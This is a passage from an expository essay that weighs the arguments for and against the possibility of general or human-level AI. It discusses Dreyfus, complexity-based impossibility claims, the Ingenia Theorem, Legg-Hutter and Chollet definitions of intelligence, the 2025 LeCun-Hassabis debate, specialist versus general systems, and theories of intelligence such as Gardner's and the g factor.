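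Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later had the international chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding numbers that he heard at about one a second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, so he was probably not working through lines of play step by step.

Turing had already answered part of this argument in 1950. He distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body works. People may lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still be subject to exact laws of behaviour. A neural network trained to drive, for example, follows exact rules of arithmetic but has no written rule about when to change gear.

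Trained networks have in this way confirmed much of Dreyfus's criticism, but most of it no longer applies to present AI. He was right that programmers would not reach human skill by writing it down. He also discussed a 1960 example from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in which a boy finds his toy box and the text says, "The box was in the pen." A reader has to know roughly how big boxes and pens are to tell that the pen is a playpen. Bar-Hillel thought no imaginable program would manage this. Present language models do so routinely, and they also handle new sentences on the same pattern, though nobody has given them a table of sizes.

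Dreyfus accepted that his objection about rules did not apply to networks, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do. He illustrated this with a story, probably apocryphal, about an army network trained to find tanks in photographs of a forest. The photographs with tanks were taken on different days from those without, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Even if the story is false, there is a real danger that a network may fit its examples using features its builders never considered.

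His claim about the body is harder to settle. A language model has no body, but it learns from text written by people who do. Its successes therefore show that a system can get much of the benefit of bodily experience second-hand, but not that intelligence can arise without that experience.

### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman gave a newer argument from biology in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an object presents to a creature with goals. Kauffman's favourite example is a screwdriver, which can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door, or scratch an itch. Nobody can list all its uses, because new situations create new ones. The next use also can't be deduced from the earlier ones, since nothing about driving screws implies wedging doors. They conclude that an algorithm cannot deal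 with affordances, whereas organisms constantly discover and exploit them. They think general intelligence depends on this ability, so AI research cannot achieve it within its present algorithmic framework. Their claim is about what machines can do, and it is much broader than Dreyfus's because it covers trained networks as well as written rules.

The step from "nobody can list an object's uses in advance" to "no algorithm can find them" is doubtful. Organisms don't have a complete list either. A crow that needs a hook only has to find one thing that works, and it can try again when something fails. A program can do the same. It can use what it has learned about shape, weight and stiffness to suggest a use, then test it in a simulation or in the world.

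Koivisto and Grassini (2023) gave 256 people and three chatbots a standard creativity test, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, in this case a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, though the best human ideas equalled or beat theirs. These were early systems, and suggesting a use for a rope is easier than noticing one while trying to get down from a roof. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that algorithms cannot deal with new uses at all.

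Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman also argue that an organism, unlike a computer, has goals of its own because it must keep itself alive. This may be true of present systems, but it is a claim about where goals come from. A system given its goal by someone else could still be very good at finding ways to achieve it.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that it is mathematically impossible for any AI to equal human intelligence. They make this argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) and keep its core in a revised and expanded second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025). Reviewers of the first edition have reconstructed the argument in detail. The version by Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, can be summarized in these steps.

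1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer intelligence of the human level is to emulate the brain in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Such a model of a complex system is mathematically impossible.
5. So machine intelligence of the human level is impossible.

A complex system, in the sense used here, gains and loses parts, which have different and changeable functions. It draws on a steady supply of energy, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is also chaotic, so small errors in a description of its present state grow by a constant factor in each interval of time. If the error doubles every day, an error of one part in a thousand is as large as the quantity itself after about ten days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only another ten days. This is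 why nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year.

The conclusion would limit machine behaviour in principle. But the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, points out that "emulation" can mean two things. Someone may want to copy a particular hurricane well enough to predict where it will come ashore, or only to produce a realistic hurricane. Meteorologists' models can often do the second when they fail at the first. Copying a particular person's brain, perhaps in the hope of living on as software, would be like the first task. Building an intelligent machine is more like the second, because the machine needs human-level abilities but does not have to do what any actual person would have done. Living brains also remain intelligent despite constant disturbance by noise, so intelligence can hardly depend on one exact course of events.

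Landgrebe and Smith also argue that people cope with the world's many complex systems, but that a machine could do so only if it had a model good enough to predict them. Simon replies that people cope with hurricanes partly by using imperfect computer models. If imperfect models are enough for coping, machines don't need perfect ones, and if they aren't enough, people don't cope either. Rapaport makes a similar point about self-driving cars, for which Landgrebe and Smith demand the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers don't offer that. A reasonable standard is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers, even if some are of new kinds.

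The premise that nobody can model complex systems well enough also lacks the support that a claim of mathematical impossibility needs. Landgrebe and Smith cite the halting problem as an example of such an impossibility, but Rapaport observes that they have no comparable proof of their own. Much of their evidence is that no known kind of mathematics can model these systems well enough. To exclude unknown kinds, they appeal to the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. The specialists they rely on for complex systems theory reject the idea that such systems are inherently incomprehensible.

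Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data to train a network that would respond appropriately in any given conversation. Language models have since made this claim look much more doubtful, although they, like people, don't respond appropriately in every conversation.

Simon thinks a weaker version of the argument deserves consideration, namely that a machine might need something like the brain's complexity, even if it did not have to copy any particular brain. He sees no reason, though, why software could not be complex in the required sense. During training, a network's weights keep changing, small differences can lead to different results, and its parts take on different functions. He agrees with Landgrebe and Smith about the limits of the AI systems of 2023, but is not convinced by their subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*.

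### Learning human behaviour from data

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant much more than the other critics. They assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. They deny that anyone can find it by machine learning in a realistic time. Their argument is thus about practical feasibility, and they offer a proof.

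They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, without errors or bias, and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n binary digits, with something a person might do in it. The probability distribution behind the examples is called D. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

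Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of behaviours people might show in situation s. The fraction is the chance of picking a human behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) may be very small, so long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human in a given situation, so that guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², Dr Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 1.01% of the time. Her method for finding the program may also fail often, provided its chance of success doesn't become negligible.

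van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia Theorem. No method can reliably meet even this standard in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, given standard assumptions that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that each pair a string of digits with a single 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, fast program predicts the 0 or 1 perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Cryptography offers some intuition for why, because a good cipher looks random to anyone without the key, but a short program that contains the key predicts it perfectly.

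Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that always met her standard. Anyone could use it to solve the puzzle by treating the strings as "situations" and the final digits as "behaviours", running the method several times, and testing the resulting programs on fresh examples. If a perfect program existed, the method would find a program that beat chance, and if none existed, nothing it found would beat chance by a noticeable amount. The test would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. Since no fast solution exists, neither does Dr Ingenia's method.

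Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may seem human in casual use but must go wrong in a number of situations that grows exponentially with their complexity. The claims made in 2026 that human-level AI has arrived would not by themselves change the researchers' view, since they expect impressive systems that fail closer tests.

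### Hard in the worst case, or hard in this case

The problem with the proof is that it changes what D stands for. As Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, D begins as the distribution of human behaviour but becomes any distribution from which a fast program can draw examples. Perfect-vs-Chance has no special connection with human beings. The proof therefore shows that no fast method learns every such distribution, which computer scientists had long accepted in substance. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the distributions that no fast method can learn.

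Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to other tasks. He first replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. Every step of the proof works as before, so learning to classify those photographs would be intractable, yet networks have done it well since 2012. One could object that these networks make mistakes, or that a fixed collection of pictures tells us little about how difficulty grows. So he adds a simpler task, deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. The same proof would imply that this task isn't learnable, although it certainly is.

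Computer scientists distinguish here between worst-case and typical difficulty. A problem is intractable in the worst case if every method is too slow on some inputs, even if it is fast on others. One example is the problem of making every condition in a list true at once. If each condition has the form "X or Y", then Y must be true whenever X is false, so each choice forces others, and a program can quickly follow the chains until it finds a solution or a contradiction. If a condition may have three parts, "X or Y or Z", a false X no longer settles which of the others is true, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every list. The general problem is therefore intractable as far as anyone knows, but lists with only two-part conditions are easy to solve.

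Human behaviour has a lot of this helpful structure. Chess players make legal moves, writers mostly produce grammatical sentences, and photographs have edges and surfaces. A learning method can exploit such structure through its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no bias helps equally on all problems, but Dr Ingenia needs only one that suits human behaviour. Children offer some evidence that such a bias exists, since they learn to behave like the people around them within a few years. However, they start with a brain that evolution has shaped, and their success doesn't show how to give a machine an equally good start.

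A defender of the theorem might look for human behaviour that really is unlearnable, such as carrying out by hand an algorithm that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the result gives no clue to the method. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and if the training data include the written steps, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key of a cipher, learning will certainly fail, but for an uninteresting reason. He also doubts that people run arbitrary algorithms. They may mostly use known ones, whose code may already be in the data.

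Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij's group that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. His objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. Van Rooij's group does not seem to have replied directly, and other cognitive science papers have cited the theorem as an established result. Guerzhoy's objection is convincing for now, because the proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour that shows it to be one of the hard cases, and no one has such a description.

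In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues that if no physical process could produce beings with human language in a feasible time, it would be astonishing that evolution did so on Earth. This counts against the view that human-level intelligence is intractable for every physical process. It is a weaker objection to the Ingenia Theorem, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour and had billions of years and a whole planet to work with.

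Even a repaired theorem would apply only to systems that have to resemble people. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human-like or -level" AI as if the two went together, but their formula counts an action as a success only if a person might have taken it. A strong chess program often chooses moves that hardly any person would consider, and the formula would count these as failures even though they help the program beat the best human players.

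## General, universal and specialised intelligence

A program that beats every human chess player but can do nothing else is not what most people mean by an intelligent machine. The phrase "any purpose" suggests a single system that is good at everything, or at least at everything people are good at. Whether such a system is possible depends on what "everything" includes, and researchers disagree widely about that.

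### A score over all computable environments

The widest definition in common use covers every environment that a computer could simulate. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condenses them into one sentence: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, observes the results and receives rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and keeps the coins if it is right. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent detects this after a few rounds and changes its guess.

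They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, which sets the probability of each observation and reward |
| E | All computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
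| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its description. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The weights therefore favour agents that expect simple patterns. For example, an intelligence test may ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives the first four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58.

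Legg and Hutter's measure also favours agents that do well in a range of environments. Suppose one agent earns the full reward of 1 in an environment that takes 20 bits to describe, and nothing anywhere else. It scores 2^(−20), or about one in a million. Another agent earns only half the reward in each of two simpler environments, of 5 and 8 bits. It scores ½ × (1/32 + 1/256), or about 0.018, roughly 18,000 times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations.

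Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require knowing what every shorter program outputs, and because of the halting problem, no general method can tell whether those still running will ever finish. Legg and Hutter suggest that a practical test could replace K with a measure that also counts running time.

A less obvious difficulty is that a program's length depends on the universal machine that runs it, called the reference machine. This matters little for K itself, because a program of fixed length can translate programs for one machine into programs for another. But the extra bits can change the weights enormously. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment in which the agent's first action determines whether it receives full reward or none for ever. A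 suitable choice of reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent that happens to make the right first choice then scores above 0.999, and one that makes the wrong choice scores below 0.001, however well either does in every other environment.

Leike and Hutter use a related construction to prove that any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, can score as close as anyone likes to the maximum, given a suitable reference machine. They regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that a standard machine be able to simulate it with a short program, but then someone must decide which machine is standard. This is partly self-criticism, since Hutter helped to invent the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects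 Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

Even on a sensible reference machine, the agent with the highest average score would not be the best at every task. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score, though no computer could run it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of roads, whereas Google's self-driving system already had a good deal of knowledge about its surroundings. Google's system would do worse than AIXI at tasks other than driving.

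### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, says he thinks performance scores measure the wrong thing. He explains that developers can make a program perform well at a known task by building in the solution or by supplying unlimited training data. Suppose a program stores millions of situations from a video game, each with a good action, and in any new situation copies the action stored for the most similar one. With enough examples it will play very well, but it will have learned almost nothing it could use in a different game.

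He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. This measure accounts for what the system started with (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the new tasks differ from those it practised. If two programs become equally good at a card game, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent on this definition, provided its designers didn't build in the strategy.

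Legg and Hutter's score also rewards fast learning, since an agent that learns slowly loses reward early on. But knowledge built into the agent counts fully towards its score, whereas Chollet credits that knowledge to the engineer.

Chollet also denies that human intelligence is universal. People who run well tend to swim and jump well too, which is why we speak of general physical fitness, yet even the fittest person couldn't survive on Venus. Chollet thinks human intelligence is likewise general but limited. Evolution favoured adaptability, so people can learn linear algebra and the piano, which their ancestors never needed, but they can't multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads or find their way around in four dimensions. They can quickly find a nearly shortest route through a few dots on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes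 to the farthest dot.

Chollet concludes that "general intelligence" makes sense only relative to a stated range of tasks, and that AI researchers should use the human range because it is the only one they can meaningfully assess. He thinks future systems might learn more efficiently than people or cover a wider range of tasks.

His own test, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles that are easy for people but that a system should not be able to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles. This objection applies more to the test than to the definition, which someone could apply to languages or laboratory skills. It still matters in practice, because any comparison of learning efficiency needs a particular set of tasks.

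### Why no learner is best at every problem

Both sides in the dispute about general intelligence appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a hidden rule labels each of three objects, A, B and C, with a 0 or a 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C.

| Labels of A and B | Rules that still fit (labels of A, B, C) |
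|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000 or 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010 or 011 |
| 1, 0 | 100 or 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110 or 111 |

In every row, the two remaining rules give C different labels. If all eight rules are equally likely, any prediction about C is right half the time, so a learner that predicts C will match its neighbours does no better than one that predicts the opposite. In 1996, the computer scientist David Wolpert proved more generally that, averaged over all ways of labelling things 0 or 1, every learner gets exactly 50% of the unseen cases right.

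The result depends on treating all rules as equally likely. Suppose instead that half of all problems use one of the two uniform rules, 000 and 111, while the other six rules share the remaining half equally. After seeing 0 and 0, a learner should predict 0, because 000 is three times as likely as 001. A learner that always expects the pattern to continue is right two-thirds of the time overall, while one that always predicts the opposite is right one-third of the time.

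Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems are uneven in this way. If all strings of digits are equally likely, at most 1 in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. Almost all the problems in Wolpert's average are therefore noise, with no pattern to learn. Photographs, sentences and hospital records do have patterns, so they compress well.

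Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns even on data very unlike the kind they were built for. They rearranged tables of data, on topics such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks favoured the correct labels over random ones, even though the images showed nothing recognisable. The language model GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences with short formulas, and this bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained language models, whose weights were random, showed some of this bias.

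This evidence suggests that one kind of network can learn many kinds of problem. It doesn't show that a single trained network can excel at all of them at once, which is more a question of limited capacity than of bias. But the theorem by itself gives no reason to think that broad ability is impossible. Legg and Hutter had already made this point in reply to critics who said the theorem ruled out universal intelligence. Their formula does not weight all environments equally, so the theorem does not apply to it.

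### The exchange of December 2025

People in the AI industry usually call their goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI that is as smart as people at a wide range of tasks. Sullivan (2025) observes in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* that the definition has proved flexible, and companies have used the quest for AGI to attract investment and charm policymakers.

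In December 2025 two prominent researchers argued in public about whether the idea of general intelligence makes sense. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which he considers very specialised and general only in appearance. He gave chess as an example, because playing it well takes a fast search through a huge tree of possible moves, and people have too little memory for that. He had held this view for some time. In a lecture at Columbia University, described in Currin's (2024) *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, he said that the only problems we can imagine are, naturally, those that we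 can imagine.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", and argued that brains and large AI models, as approximate Turing machines, can in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that humans, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

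The appeal to Turing machines is weaker than it seems, because a home computer from the 1980s is also an approximate Turing machine and nobody calls it generally intelligent. Hassabis spoke of learning, which is harder than following instructions, but with unlimited memory and data, a program that only memorises examples can also learn any task with a finite number of cases. We admire people for how much they learn from little time and data, which is unrelated to universality in Turing's sense.

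His point about inventing chess is better because it concerns breadth, and it fits Chollet's observation that human abilities extend well beyond the tasks that shaped them. LeCun's example only shows how well people play chess. They play badly compared with machines, but that doesn't mean they can learn only a narrow range of things.

Neither man claimed that the language models of the day were sufficient. LeCun thinks such models will not reach human-level intelligence by themselves. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos the following month that Hassabis saw a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, but not from models built exactly like today's, and thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs.

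### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun and three colleagues set out his side at length in February 2026, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They separate two reasons for calling people general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as plan, walk, reason and recognise objects. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to medicine.

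They respond to the first reason by suggesting that we ask that ordinary adult to play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. They respond to the second with the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. He represents the most that human adaptation has achieved in chess, yet writing a program that plays far better is no longer difficult. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that our admiration reflects the limits of our species. Many animals also do things that people cannot do well, such as bats, which find their way by echoes.

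The Carlsen argument has the same weakness as LeCun's remark about chess. A person could be mediocre by machine standards at ten thousand tasks and still have general intelligence in the ordinary sense, just as a country doctor practises general medicine without being the best at any branch of it. The argument does show that human performance is a poor guide to how well a task can be done.

Goldfeder and colleagues then propose three tests for a definition of AI's long-term goal. The goal must be achievable, it must be consistent (if it is called general, it must be general), and there must be a way to measure progress towards it. They think the well-known definitions fail.

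| Definition | Their objection |
|---|---|
| Achieving goals across all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | No system with finite resources could do well on so many tasks |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills (Chollet) | Inconsistent, because he takes human intelligence as the model of generality while admitting it is general only in a limited sense |
| Doing nearly any cognitive task that people can do (Hassabis) | Inconsistent, because it covers only human tasks, and only cognitive ones |
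| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Impossible to assess, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

The first objection depends on treating Legg and Hutter's formula as a goal that a system must fully reach. If the formula is used as a scale instead, it can still rank agents with low scores, at least in theory. The charge of inconsistency is more about the word "general" than the proposals themselves, since Chollet and Hassabis could drop the word and keep everything else.

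Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has this intelligence if it can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that they cannot do. The authors measure it by how quickly the system learns new tasks. They admit that their definition is close to Chollet's but, unlike him, they refuse to call such a system general and reject human performance as the standard for measuring progress.

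Their proposal doesn't pass their own third test as easily as they suggest. Anyone measuring speed of learning still has to choose which tasks to time, and the list of possible tasks is as long as the one they criticise OpenAI for. They limit it to tasks with "utility" but leave others to define that term. The goal is also very ambitious, since a system that could learn to beat people at any human activity would count as generally intelligent under almost every definition they reject.

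### How small is a tiny fraction?

In their answer to Hassabis, Goldfeder and colleagues say that people can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible problems, and feel general because they cannot see their blind spots. The first claim is true, as counting the possible functions shows. A problem with n inputs, each either 0 or 1, has 2^n combinations of inputs. A function assigns an answer of 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^(2^n) different functions.

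| Inputs (n) | Combinations (2^n) | Functions (2^(2^n)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |

Ten yes-or-no questions already allow vastly more functions than there are atoms in the observable universe, of which there are about 10^80.

A neural network with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, has at most 2^(16 trillion) different settings. 44 yes-or-no inputs have about 17.6 trillion combinations, so there are about 2^(17.6 trillion) functions that give a yes-or-no output for each combination. However the network is trained, it can compute at most about one in 2^(1.6 trillion) of these functions. A brain also has a limited number of distinguishable states, so with a few more inputs, it could not compute most functions either.

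But we can learn almost nothing about intelligence from this fraction, because nearly all the functions it leaves out are useless. Suppose a doctor decides on a treatment from ten yes-or-no findings. A sensible rule, such as "treat if the patient has both a fever and a stiff neck", fits on one line. A typical one of the 1.8 × 10^308 possible rules is a list of 1,024 unrelated answers, one for each combination of findings. It has no shorter description, and no one would have any reason to learn it. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks from their own definition but count them when describing how little people can do.

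The share of useful, structured problems that people can learn would be more relevant, but nobody has a way to count those problems. The failures Chollet lists, such as those involving long routes and four dimensions, show that people can't learn all of them, but not that the share they can learn is tiny.

### What is left of the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about words. LeCun and his colleagues use "general" to mean something close to "universal", while Hassabis uses it for a very broad but limited range. Both accept that finite systems must specialise to some degree. Currin reports that LeCun also believes machines can reach human-level intelligence, so his objection to the term AGI is no reason to expect AI to stop short of that level. The meaning of the term also changes as systems improve. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on its Gemini models, thinks that seven years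 earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Vinyals says they still lack the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs.

Even when researchers agree on terms, they disagree about whether to measure AI only on tasks humans can do, as Chollet recommends for now, or also on useful tasks outside that range, as Goldfeder and colleagues prefer. The choice affects what they build, because a laboratory that tests only human skills may overlook a machine's ability to do something useful that no person can do.

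They also disagree about whether one system can be the best at many things, or whether specialised systems will always do better. Experiments can help to settle this question, unlike the argument over the word "general".

### Do specialists win?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with limited resources does better if it devotes all of them to one job. They compare such a system to an animal, which rarely has the best combination of traits for any one habitat if it has traits for many. A similar effect in machine learning is negative transfer, in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another because both compete for the same weights. They doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry could match a specialist at either.

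The argument is weaker when tasks overlap, as they often do. A model that learns algebra can use it in physics, engineering and accounting, so adding a task may take few extra resources, or may even improve performance on the old ones. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that this happens when tasks share a structure. They also make an exception for a general system that contains specialised parts and sends each problem to the right one, as many large language models do. This exception makes their claim hard to disprove, because a general model that beat every specialist might itself contain specialised parts.

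The clearest test is to compare whole systems on the same kind of problem. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, sets six problems worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's problems, which people first translated into formal language. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, while AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, though some solutions took up to three days.

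A year later, general language models did better. Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini, and OpenAI used an experimental reasoning model. Each model read the problems in ordinary language, wrote its proofs in prose within the contest's time limits, and solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. The contest's graders marked Gemini's answers, while former medallists marked OpenAI's.

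This counts against the idea that a specialist must always win, but the comparison is imperfect. The problems were different, and all of AI had advanced in the meantime. Google had also given its version of Gemini extra training on mathematical reasoning, with a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems, and AlphaProof relied partly on a language model. Specialists had improved too. Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing proofs in Lean, also solved five of the 2025 problems. The results are therefore better evidence that general models had caught up than that they had made specialists obsolete.

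In chess the specialists were far ahead when general models played a public tournament in August 2025. OpenAI's o3 won it, beating xAI's Grok 4 by four games to nil in the final. Carlsen, who commented on the games, put o3's strength at about 1,200 on the usual rating scale, the level of a casual club player. His own peak rating is 2,882, and Stockfish, a leading chess program, is stronger still. On this scale a player rated d points below an opponent can expect a share of the points equal to

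1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in every eleven games. With a deficit of 1,600, roughly the gap between o3 and Carlsen, that falls to about one point in every 10,000 games.

Reasoning models have improved a great deal since then, so those ratings are a poor guide to how well the best models play in late 2026. There is still good reason to expect Stockfish to stay ahead of a language model that plays unaided, because Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second, while the model has to produce many tokens to think through a single line of play. The architecture is not the main obstacle. In 2024 Google DeepMind trained a transformer on ten million games with Stockfish's evaluations, and it reached grandmaster strength in fast online games without searching ahead, though it could only play chess.

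Chess also shows that a general method of learning can produce specialised players. AlphaZero, another Google DeepMind program, used the same procedure to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone, with a separate network for each game. In a match of 1,000 chess games, it beat the Stockfish of the time by 155 wins to 6, with the rest drawn. That version of Stockfish contained a lot of chess knowledge that people had written by hand. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that methods that rely on more computing power tend to beat those that rely on human expertise, but they still expect a system that concentrates on one task to do better than one that does not.

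Protein folding is their main example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. Dedicated systems probably still do this better than general-purpose models. They output positions for thousands of atoms and are trained on laboratory measurements of shape, which are of little use to a model trained mainly on text.

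Yet even here broader systems have sometimes beaten narrower ones. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs as well as proteins. Its developers reported that it predicted how drug-like molecules attach to proteins more accurately than programs built for that task. The same physics governs all these molecules, so what the model learns about one kind can help it with another.

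A specialised system's advantage over a general one matters less if the general system can use it as a tool. A language model with access to Stockfish can play chess at Stockfish's strength, and one with access to AlphaFold can request a protein structure and reason about the result. People benefit from such tools in the same way. The general system must still recognise when a tool applies, supply the right input and notice when the output looks wrong, and broad knowledge helps with these tasks.

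A general AI system might lose every game to Stockfish, a specialised chess engine, and still beat every human player. So even if specialised systems always outperform general ones, general systems need not stay below human ability.

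## Forms of intelligence and whether they can be ranked

A pocket calculator and a schoolchild can both work out that 47 × 86 is 4,042. The child multiplies digit by digit and carries, while the calculator switches patterns of ones and zeros. The child also does better on almost any other question. A form of intelligence includes both a system's profile of abilities and the way it produces them. Step 3, the claim that nothing ties the procedure to the human pattern, implies that forms other than the human one are possible. If so, it isn't obvious that anyone can rank them, and "smarter than people" may have no clear meaning.

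### Separate intelligences and the general factor

The same doubt arises about people. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner argued that people have several separate intelligences. He listed seven: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily, understanding other people and understanding oneself. He later added an eighth, for recognising kinds of plants, animals and other natural things. Part of his evidence came from brain injury, which can destroy one ability and spare another. The Soviet composer Vissarion Shebalin lost much of his speech and comprehension after a stroke in 1959, but he later wrote a symphony.

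People who do well on one mental test, however, tend to do well on others. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in classics also tended to do well in French, mathematics and even telling musical notes apart. Psychologists have repeatedly found this pattern, and they summarise it by factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that would account for the correlations among many tests. In the simplest case there is one such quantity, g, and each test has a loading, its correlation with g. The correlation between two tests should then equal the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, for example, would correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance that g explains, here 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average. In real sets of tests, the average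 is often between 40% and 50%.

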